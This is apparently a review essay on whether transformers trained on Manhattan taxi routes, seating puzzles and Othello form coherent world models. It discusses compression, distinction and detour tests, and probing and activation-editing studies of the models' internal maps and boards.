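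Suppose each continuation independently has the same chance *d* of producing a disagreement. A pair then passes with probability (1 − *d*)³⁰, which equals 0.50 when *d* is about 2.3%. A model that was consistent on almost 98% of complete continuations would therefore score only 0.50. If each continuation were 40 turns long, that would be about one inconsistent turn in 1,700.

This calculation rests on an assumption, and Vafa and colleagues don't report the actual rate of disagreement per continuation. Uniform disagreement gives the lowest average rate that could produce a score of 0.50. For example, if half the pairs agreed on everything and the other half disagreed on everything, the score would also be 0.50, but the average disagreement would be 50%.

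Some evidence suggests that disagreements are not spread evenly across pairs, at least for the shortest-path model. Its compression score was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If disagreements were spread evenly, a score of 0.14 after 10 samples would fall below 0.003 after 30. Most of its failing pairs must therefore disagree often enough to fail within the first few samples. The same breakdown for the random-walk model would show whether its score comes from rare errors everywhere or frequent errors in some places, but the paper gives it only for shortest paths.

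The threshold is another source of strictness. A turn that gets 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as a complete disagreement. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds, on smaller samples. They also tried a rule called top-*p*, which accepts the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. For the random-walk model the results were:

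| A token counts as accepted if | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| its probability exceeds 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| its probability exceeds 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| its probability exceeds 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| its probability exceeds 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| it is among the top tokens that make up 99.9% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

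The paper concludes that the models are incoherent at every threshold, citing the two extremes. At a threshold of 10%, compression collapses, and at 0.0001% the model accepts so much that it can no longer tell states apart. These results are correct, but those at intermediate thresholds are considerably better. At 0.01%, compression reaches 0.79 and distinction is still nearly perfect, so many of the disagreements at 1% probably concern turns to which the model assigns low probability after either history. The shortest-path model still does poorly at 0.01%, with compression of only 0.36 and distinction scores of 0.29.

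### Drawing the implied maps

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections in place and follows each generated route turn by turn. It draws the real street when a turn is legal. When a turn is illegal, it adds a street in that direction, ending at whichever nearby intersection allows the most remaining directions to be followed. In the main version, an added street can span at most half a mile, and no intersection can have more than four exits.

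The algorithm therefore departs from the real map only when a route requires it. The researchers ran it on 6,400 routes from each model, between random origins and destinations in Manhattan. The map for the random-walk model contains streets labelled "NW" that head east, and many that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The published picture shows Manhattan covered in tangled red lines.

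A few errors in thousands of routes can produce many red lines, so the researchers added a control. They took valid routes and changed a direction at random in about 20% of them, matching the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes is much closer to the real map than the model's is. The random-walk model's errors are therefore not just occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

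The control doesn't cover a driver who has a correct map but is wrong about the taxi's location on it, and Beckmann and colleagues argue that this is what goes wrong inside the model. The drawing rules may also make the maps look worse. Invented streets take up exits that real streets need, so one error can prevent the algorithm from fitting later routes, even legal ones. With a limit of four exits, the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, and with a limit of eight it failed to fit 1,491. The maps illustrate the model's inconsistency, but they shouldn't be read as pictures of something stored in the network.

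### Detours

A driver with a good map can cope with a closed road. In the detour test, the researchers replaced the model's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with another legal direction. Random detours use any legal direction, and adversarial detours use the one the model ranked lowest. The researchers always left a valid route to the destination within the 100-step limit. The table shows the fraction of valid routes, with standard errors of up to 0.05.

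| Training data | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
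| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model finished 99% of its routes without detours, but only 8% when one turn in ten was a detour. When 1% of turns were detours, it finished 69%. Routes in its training data average about 38 turns, and a route of that length has a 0.99³⁸, or about 68%, chance of having no detours. This roughly suggests that almost any detour made the model fail to finish.

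This is expected if the model learned little beyond what shortest paths look like. A wrong turn produces a sequence of moves that appears in no shortest path, and the training data has no examples of recovery. In terms of the theorems discussed earlier, the model is highly competent on undisturbed trips but fails the robustness condition badly, so its lack of a coherent map contradicts none of them.

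The random-walk model completes 97% of its routes when half of its turns are random detours, and 74% when three quarters are, despite a compression score of only 0.50. Its training routes wander constantly, so they resemble routes with detours. If compression measured what a driver needs from a map, the model would probably fail more often at the 50% detour rate.

Vafa and colleagues see the detour results as support for their compression and distinction tests, because the model that scores best on those tests also handles detours best. But the comparison includes only three models, and the random-walk model differs from the others in its training data. Broad training data could improve both test scores and detour performance without either causing the other.

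### Longer training and other objectives

Later experiments on the same data help separate these explanations. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the shortest-path experiment with a transformer of the same dimensions and got almost identical results: 0.108 on compression, 0.357 and 0.210 on distinction, and 69% valid routes with 1% detours.

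They then changed the training objective. Their best model learned to predict the next eight tokens instead of one, and was also penalized for wrongly predicting its own future internal activity. This raised the average similarity between its internal vectors for the same state from 0.69 to 0.85. But compression rose only to 0.143, and success with 1% detours rose only to 73%. Better objectives apparently can't do much for a model trained only on shortest paths.

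Random walks leave more room for improvement. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) noticed that performance on this dataset is still improving after one pass, where the original study stopped, so they trained for six. They compared plain next-token training with three other objectives, including their own, NextLat. NextLat also trains a small helper network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This encourages the transformer to keep a running summary of the sequence, which its design doesn't otherwise require.

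| Training objective | Valid routes, no detours | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead (MTP) | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens ahead, another method (JTP) | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next internal state (NextLat) | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Even the plain transformer outperforms the original random-walk model here, scoring 0.65 against 0.50 on compression and 85% against 74% at the highest detour rate. Part of the original model's shortfall was therefore probably due to stopping its training early. The table also weakens the evidence for a link between compression and handling detours. The model trained with JTP has half the compression score of the plain transformer but handles detours slightly better, and the MTP model matches NextLat on detours with a lower compression score. All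 four models had the same training data, so this comparison is cleaner than the original one.

Evidence that broad data matters also comes from outside Manhattan. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 9B on plans in two artificial planning domains, including Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. They trained some versions on near-optimal plans and others on random sequences of valid actions. The versions trained on random sequences generally recovered the domain's rules better, both in their internal activity and in the probabilities they gave to valid and invalid actions. Every version began as the same network, so its size can't explain the difference. Vafa and colleagues report a similar gap in Othello between models trained on synthetic games and models trained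 on tournament games.

### Seating puzzles for language models

The 2024 study also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Newer systems have since overtaken all eight models. Typical statements in the puzzles are "person A is in seat 1" and "person B is two seats away from person C." The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if at least one of those arrangements also satisfies it.

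The researchers had no access to the models' token probabilities, so they tested the models by asking them questions. For the compression test, they wrote two different lists of statements that allow the same arrangements, then asked after each list whether a further statement was possible. They did this with five further statements for each pair of lists, and any difference between the two sets of answers counted as failure. The models could reason step by step before answering. In the table, "solves the puzzle" means naming the arrangement when the statements determine it completely.

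| Model | Solves the puzzle | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

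GPT-4 solved every puzzle and scored only 0.21 on compression. The best compression score was 0.53, from the larger Qwen model. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, which its own table contradicts.)

Strict scoring explains less of the low score here than it did for the taxis, because there are only five chances to fail. By the same illustrative arithmetic, a score of 0.21 corresponds to disagreement on about 27% of statements. That is a high rate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had an incoherent picture of the seats. A solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but misjudged one statement in six at random would score about 0.20. The questions are also harder than the puzzles, because they require tracking several possible arrangements and checking a new statement against all of them, rather than finding the one arrangement that fits.

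Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the seating puzzles on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later test of a general-purpose model uses chess. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the first 5 to 50 moves of 10,000 real games and asked it to write out the position. They then sampled sequences of four legal moves from the position it wrote and checked whether these were also legal from the true position. About 60% were legal for the shortest games and 1.5% for the longest. If each of the four moves were equally likely to be legal, those shares would correspond to about 88% and 35% per move. Errors in writing down the board also lower the score, so the test does not purely measure whether the model tracked the game.

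Tests on newer models mostly measure something other than coherence. *From Word to World* (2025) tests whether language models can predict the next state of a simulated environment described in text. On SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, open models reached 98% accuracy after training on the environment's transitions. This tests transitions directly but doesn't check whether two histories that lead to the same state produce the same predictions. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) applies the idea of consistency to current language models, but for open-ended requests, where no automaton determines the right answer.

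A third approach is to have the language model write down its world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five models wrote 135 descriptions of games, giving the states, actions and transitions in a form meant to be executable. The researchers compared these with reference versions up to three transitions from the start. This tests the language model's explicit world model, which may differ from the implicit one behind its predictions.

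## What the Manhattan model contains inside

The random-walk model's tangled routes could come from a wrong map of Manhattan or from errors in tracking the taxi's position on an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's internal activity in September 2026 to find out which. They found accurate representations of nearly every intersection, a less complete record of the streets between them, and a specific fault in how the model locates the taxi. The internal representations of the two models trained on shortest paths look much worse, as their outputs suggest.

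### Intersections

The random-walk model has 48 layers and passes a vector of 1,600 numbers from each layer to the next at every token. Beckmann and colleagues averaged this vector over many moments when the taxi was at a given intersection, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each of 4,516 intersections its own direction. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current vector.

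At layer 18, this simple method found the right intersection 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a conventional trained probe. The simple method's accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of intersections, and 78% for the worst one.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. Suppose a taxi must turn north at intersection X to reach its destination, but would have to turn west at intersection T to reach the same place. When the taxi arrived at X, they subtracted X's direction from the activity at layer 11 and added T's. The edit works if the model now predicts "west". In 200 such scenes, the model chose the right move for T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection's direction.

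Across all 24,877 scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested. The paper's headline figure of 99.3% counts every intersection where the edit worked at least once. The scenes are easy, with the taxi one move into its ride and one move from its goal, but the results are good evidence that the model uses the directions to choose moves. The trained probe's directions worked in at most 59% of scenes, so a direction that is good for reading the position may be poor for changing it.

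### Streets

The model's representation of an intersection includes its exits. When the researchers passed an intersection's average vector from layer 31 through the model's output stage and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal, they got exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. But this doesn't show whether the model also represents where each exit leads, as a map would, so they devised two further tests.

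The *steering test* uses a short artificial prompt. The researchers replaced most of the activity with averages over many rides, added one intersection's direction, and supplied a move such as "NE". They measured which intersection's direction grew most in response. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

In the *probing test*, eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, use the model's activity during ordinary rides to predict which intersection the taxi would reach if it went that way. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, whose streets they can't simply have memorised, compared with 0.03% after training on shuffled answers.

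Like any probing result, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The steering test also gives odd results in a smaller random-walk model, where the share of streets in the top five fell from 59% to 32% over the later part of training while the probing score rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a high steering score is evidence that the model encodes the streets, but a low score is not evidence against it. That is reasonable for such an artificial prompt. Still, the evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections, and their phrase "highly faithful" fits the intersections better.

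### Tracking the taxi and heading for the goal

The model mostly relies on a running estimate of the taxi's position and doesn't recompute it from the full list of moves. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing position information from the earlier points lowered the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six past positions brought it back to 91.7%. Removing information about past moves instead of positions left it at 99.0%.

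The model also contains what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the destination's bearing, and used the average activity in each group to find a plane in which the angle corresponds to that bearing. The angle gives the destination's bearing with a median error of 18°. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way, also with a median error of 18°.

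Without the compass, the taxi still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it reached goals 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%. So making legal moves and reaching goals depend on partly separate mechanisms. Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it cut the average successful route from 3.7 times the shortest possible length to 1.3 times, although this model had trained only on random walks.

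### Superposition

The model represents 4,516 intersections in a space with 1,600 dimensions, which has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. The intersections' directions therefore overlap, which is called *superposition*. They are more crowded than they need to be. About 90% of the variation among the intersections lies in 244 dimensions, and the angle between each intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48°.

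Because the directions overlap, activity along one intersection's direction also registers along others. At an angle of 48°, the neighbour registers about two thirds of the strength. This does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. At a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in their repair experiments, the neighbour registers about 340, so random fluctuations would have to favour it by about 170 for it to exceed the true signal. If the true signal drops to 171, the margin shrinks to 57. Fluctuations along any one direction are typically around 50 even in ordinary rides, so a wrong intersection can then easily register more strongly than the true one.

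### How an illegal move comes about

Beckmann and colleagues ran what they call a *stress test*, generating rides like those used to produce the tangled maps. The start and goal were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model still reached the goal on 81% of the start–goal pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides.

Illegal moves usually occur when a ride is already long and the goal is still far away. Points with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the stress test, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves. A distant goal weakens the signal for the taxi's true position. Changing only the destination, from a nearby intersection to a distant one, weakened it in 87% of the cases tested. The noise in the other intersections' directions also grows with the length of the ride. Eventually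 a wrong intersection may become the most active, and the model may then output a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

The illegal moves fall into four main types. The last column shows how much the probability of illegal moves dropped when the researchers removed the noise and kept the true signal.

| Activity just before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Reduction from removing noise |
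|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction is most active | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is most active, but others promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with an almost unrelated direction is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for ending the ride is active, and noise is high | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were sampled by chance, even though the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%. The researchers could also cause illegal moves deliberately, by weakening the true signal and adding noise when the model had located the taxi correctly. This makes their causal account convincing, but "the model loses track of the taxi" is a slightly loose summary, because the true intersection is still the most active one in about a quarter of the failures.

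### Why intersections with the same exits lie close together

Confusing two intersections doesn't always matter. If both have exits only to the north and east, the same moves are legal at each. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model tends to give such intersections similar directions, which they call *affordance packing*. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group. That average includes the intersection itself, which raises the score slightly. By a stricter measure, 61% of intersections have the same legal moves as the intersection whose direction is closest to theirs.

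This limits the effect of a weak signal. When the true intersection's signal weakens only moderately, any intersection with a stronger signal usually has a similar direction and the same exits, so the next move is still legal. The model can then recover its position from the preceding ones. In the stress test, the most active intersection was the wrong one at 1.5% of steps, and the model returned to the right one within five moves about two thirds of the time.

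Vafa and colleagues tested walker models in 2025 that merged positions in a similar way, and took this as a sign that the models generalize from sets of legal moves rather than from the true state. The Manhattan model groups intersections but can still tell nearly all of them apart, so the grouping doesn't necessarily mean that the finer distinctions are missing.

The grouping probably begins as a shortcut. Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller random-walk model during training. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, it represented the correct set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of the individual intersections. The individual intersections separated later, while most of the grouping remained. It may persist partly because it protects against errors, but the experiments don't establish that.

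### What the compression test measured

In the original study, the random-walk model failed most clearly on the compression test, which checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, and 94 failed. In all 146, they could read the correct intersection from the model's activity at the end of both routes, so the model had not mistaken one intersection for two.

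The disagreements arise later, during the continuations. An experiment showed this with 60 pairs of 12-move routes, changing only the destination. When the goal was one to four moves away, the compression score was 0.98. When it was more than 60 moves away, the score fell to 0.17 and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.2 per thousand. The correct corner could still be read from both routes in 99.8% of cases.

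Longer continuations have more chances to fail, but length doesn't fully explain the failures. The typical continuation was about 85 moves both for goals 31 to 45 moves away and for goals more than 60 moves away, yet the score fell from 0.70 to 0.17. This model's errors are concentrated on rides to distant goals, which suggests that its middling compression score reflects frequent errors in some places rather than rare errors everywhere.

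Beckmann and colleagues go further and argue that compression largely tracks the same localization failures as their other tests. The evidence for this is strong within this model but not between models. The smaller random-walk model that Teoh and colleagues trained stays on the map in 96.7% of stress rides, against 91.5% for the large one, and completes 77.5% of rides with detours, against 63.1%. Yet the two models' compression scores are almost identical, at 0.523 and 0.524, so something else must also affect the score.

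A correct reading at the corner does not make the model's outputs coherent either. The model still makes different predictions after two histories that lead to the same state, which is what the test was designed to detect. The new evidence changes the diagnosis from a map with duplicated corners to predictions that become unreliable as the ride continues.

### How much the repair fixed

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. The researchers added the direction representing the true intersection to the model's activations at layer 11 after every move, then repeated the three tests. In this version of the detour test, they forced the model to take its least likely legal move 75% of the time.

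| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair removed about two thirds of the illegal rides in the stress test, but only a quarter of the failures with detours and a third of the compression shortfall. Some of the remaining failures have little to do with illegal moves. In a larger run of the detour test, the model stopped in the wrong place on 10.7% of rides. The repair was a fairly simple edit at a single layer, so a better one might achieve more. But the experimenters had to supply the taxi's true position at every move, and even then the model was far from perfect.

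Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. They could accept nearly all of these findings and still argue that the model's outputs fit no single street map, but they would find it harder to argue that the tangled drawings show what the random-walk model has learned about Manhattan.

### The shortest-path models

The original study trained three models, and this defence works for only one of them. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two, and to two smaller models from Teoh and colleagues:

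| Model | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Position edit works in more than half of scenes | Street probing test | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
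| Random walks, small, NextLat | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The conclusion that the shortest-path models have a poor map still holds. Both represent the direction to the destination, with errors of 23° to 26°, but show little sign of an accurate street network. This could be enough for ordinary trips, and it is consistent with the collapse in their performance when a detour takes them off the usual route.

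The 12.7% figure understates how much the shortest-path model represents about its location. It comes from comparing activity with one average vector per intersection. In a separate experiment, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages, so much of the information is present in another form. But editing the activity along the probe's directions produced the right move only 20.5% of the time, so there is little evidence that the model uses this information as the random-walk model does. The low street scores may partly reflect the difficulty of reading the position, since probes for the *current* intersection also scored only 50% and 33% at intersections left out of their training.

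The difference most likely comes from the training data. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* suggests that random sequences may help because they include a wider variety of next steps.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), supports this explanation. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained transformers on grids of 16 locations whose names changed from one sequence to the next, so the models had to infer each layout from the sequence. One model learned to continue random walks. Another received a walk that visited every location once and learned to give the shortest path between two locations.

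By the eighth of its 12 layers, the random-walk model had combined the information it used into a representation of position. Erasing the activity at past direction words such as "NORTH" before that layer ruined its performance on loops of four or more steps, while erasing it from layer 8 onward did no harm. The shortest-path model depended on the direction words throughout. It scored 100% on its own task but only 3.6% on paths across a larger grid, whereas the random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on grids of that size. In its last layers, the random-walk model also grouped locations by their available moves, as the Manhattan model does.

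Baumgartner and colleagues then trained the shortest-path model further on random walks through the grid. It generalized better, reaching 42% on the larger grid, but still depended on the direction words in every layer. Broader data introduced late in training may therefore improve a model's performance without changing its method. The two original models also had different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

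### Next-latent prediction

Changing the training objective can also encourage a good internal map. Teoh and colleagues did this with NextLat, which adds a helper network during training.

On a taxi ride, the helper predicts the transformer's final-layer vector at the next corner from the vector at the current corner and the turn "NE". Training penalizes differences between the predicted and actual vectors, and between the token probabilities they produce. The helper has no access to the rest of the ride, so the transformer has to put all the information required for the prediction into the current vector. The later vector serves as a fixed target, which guards against making all vectors alike. After training, the transformer runs without the helper.

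Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token predictions and the helper's predictions are both exact, each vector must be a *belief state*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This holds because the vector gives the probabilities for the next token, and once a token is chosen, the helper produces the next vector. Repeating these steps generates every possible future with the right probability, without using the earlier history. Real training makes neither prediction exact. If the token predictions were exact, the model's outputs would already be coherent, so the theorem is mainly about where the model stores the information.

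In Teoh and colleagues' own Manhattan tests, NextLat improved the compression and detour scores and reduced the effective number of dimensions in the model's final-layer vectors from 160 to 53. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 59%. The benefits for ordinary language were slight. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best version averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for plain training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

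Beckmann and colleagues compared the NextLat model with a plain model of the same size and amount of training. The NextLat model scored 94.8% on the street probing test, against 81.9% for the plain model. A wrong intersection was most active at 0.24% of steps in the NextLat model and 0.56% in the plain one. This makes sense, because the NextLat objective is to predict the next internal state, which requires information about where each turn leads.

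The plain model already represented nearly every intersection accurately, and a better record of the streets made its routes only slightly more reliable. The share of stress rides with no illegal move rose from 96.7% to 97.3%, the share of completed rides with detours from 77.5% to 78.5%, and the compression score from 0.523 to 0.556. These detours are harder than the random ones Teoh and colleagues used, so the detour scores aren't comparable with theirs. It is unclear why the compression scores are also lower than theirs.

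## Othello

The random-walk model of Manhattan has a good map but still gives incoherent directions. By contrast, the best-studied transformer trained on the board game Othello passes the compression, distinction and detour tests almost perfectly, yet researchers who examined its internals found what looks like a large collection of local rules, some of which are sometimes wrong.

### Why a player has to track the board

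Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the square is empty and the new disc traps at least one straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and a game lasts at most 60 moves.

The transformer receives a list of squares that doesn't include colours or show which discs have changed. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens with C5, which turns D5 black. White can now legally play only C4, C6 or E6. A model that put a disc on C5 but did not turn D5 over would get C4 and E6 right, miss C6, and wrongly allow B5, D3 and F5. Later in the game, a single move can flip discs along several lines, and the same disc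 may change colour many times.

### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic-game model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

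Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another model without any games that opened with C5, which are a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, misclassifying 1.7% in the best layer of the synthetic-game model and 9.4% in the best layer of the championship model. On an untrained network, their error rate never fell below 25%.

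The editing experiments are more convincing. Partway through a game, the researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the model's eight top-ranked moves should have been those eight. The average number of mismatches fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contain no examples of moves on such boards, so the model must be computing its moves from something like the board itself.

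A change in one layer often didn't last, because the next layer could restore the original disc, so the researchers edited several layers in a row. In their later paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues compare the network's activity to scratch paper on which many layers write parts of the board while other layers are already using it.

Linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs, but the network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. The pattern that means black on one move therefore means white on the next. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing neurons that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves. The network uses this representation because it plays both sides, and the legal moves for black become the legal moves for white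 if every disc changes colour.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the synthetic-game model. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while probes for absolute colour never got above about 75%. Editing also became much simpler. Adding a single vector in each layer to turn "yours" into "mine" cut the average number of mismatches from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older method. The researchers could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 mismatches.

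The probes would get some squares right even if the network computed nothing, because the move list alone shows which squares are empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) raises this problem for probes in general. The edits largely avoid this problem.

OthelloGPT also seems to hold only one linear copy of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions their probes had found in the sixth layer and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing among three options. The linear code also appears outside standard Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of games with different rules and could still read each game's board with linear probes, though somewhat less accurately.

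Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board did, although they had expected the network to complete the board first and then work out the legal moves. A cruder method of finding legal moves may be enough on a crowded board, where most empty squares are legal. But editing the network's internal board changed its late-game predictions as it should, with 0.11 mismatches against 1.99 without the edit. The network apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves and uses the board in at least one of them.

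### Seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven had error rates below 0.1%. Starting from weights already trained on language didn't help much, and on small datasets it often hurt. With 2,000 synthetic games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 49% starting from random weights and 74% starting from its language weights.

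The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% on the full synthetic dataset. If the first move is legal, the second is just another prediction from a legal history, so two moves should fail at most about 0.2% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard interpret the gap as difficulty with longer-term planning, but legal play doesn't require planning, and some detail of the two-move set-up may be responsible.

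Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models learn similar representations. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the second model's. For GPT-2 and BART trained on synthetic games, the similarity was 93 out of 100. They consider their results considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. That seems too generous, because a network prepares its prediction in the final layer. Models that predict the same legal moves could therefore have similar final-layer vectors even if none of them represented any discs. The editing experiments are still the best evidence that the network uses a board.

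### The rules inside the network

None of this explains how the network computes a board from a list of moves, or legal moves from a board. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager tried to reverse-engineer both steps.

Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list of moves. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the project, the first layer has one neuron for each playable square, and that neuron becomes active exactly when someone plays there. Attention then carries this information to later moves. The note traces the mechanism in detail for the last two moves and conjectures that earlier ones work the same way.

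Working out who owns a disc is much harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, follows one neuron in the second layer that applies this rule:

- If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

These three squares lie directly below A4. A player who moves to A4 often captures discs in that column, which are then the opponent's discs from the next player's point of view. But the move may have captured discs only along the top row or a diagonal.

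The note checks the rule on 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs" after the move to A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one of the discs was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake, by the fifth at the latest. Even when the rule is right, it doesn't work alone. In the one case the note analyses closely, it accounts for only 20–25% of the network's change from uncertainty about C4 to "theirs".

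The step from board to legal moves looks tidier. A move is legal if the empty square is followed, in a straight line, by one or more opposing discs and then one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. They looked for neurons whose activity indicates that the board contains at least one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which is high only if the neuron rarely fires wrongly and rarely misses a case.

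On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99. Those in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move raised coverage to 90.6%.

Switching these neurons off in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and raised that of other moves by 0.03%. But in the final layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the final-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were chosen uniformly from the legal ones.

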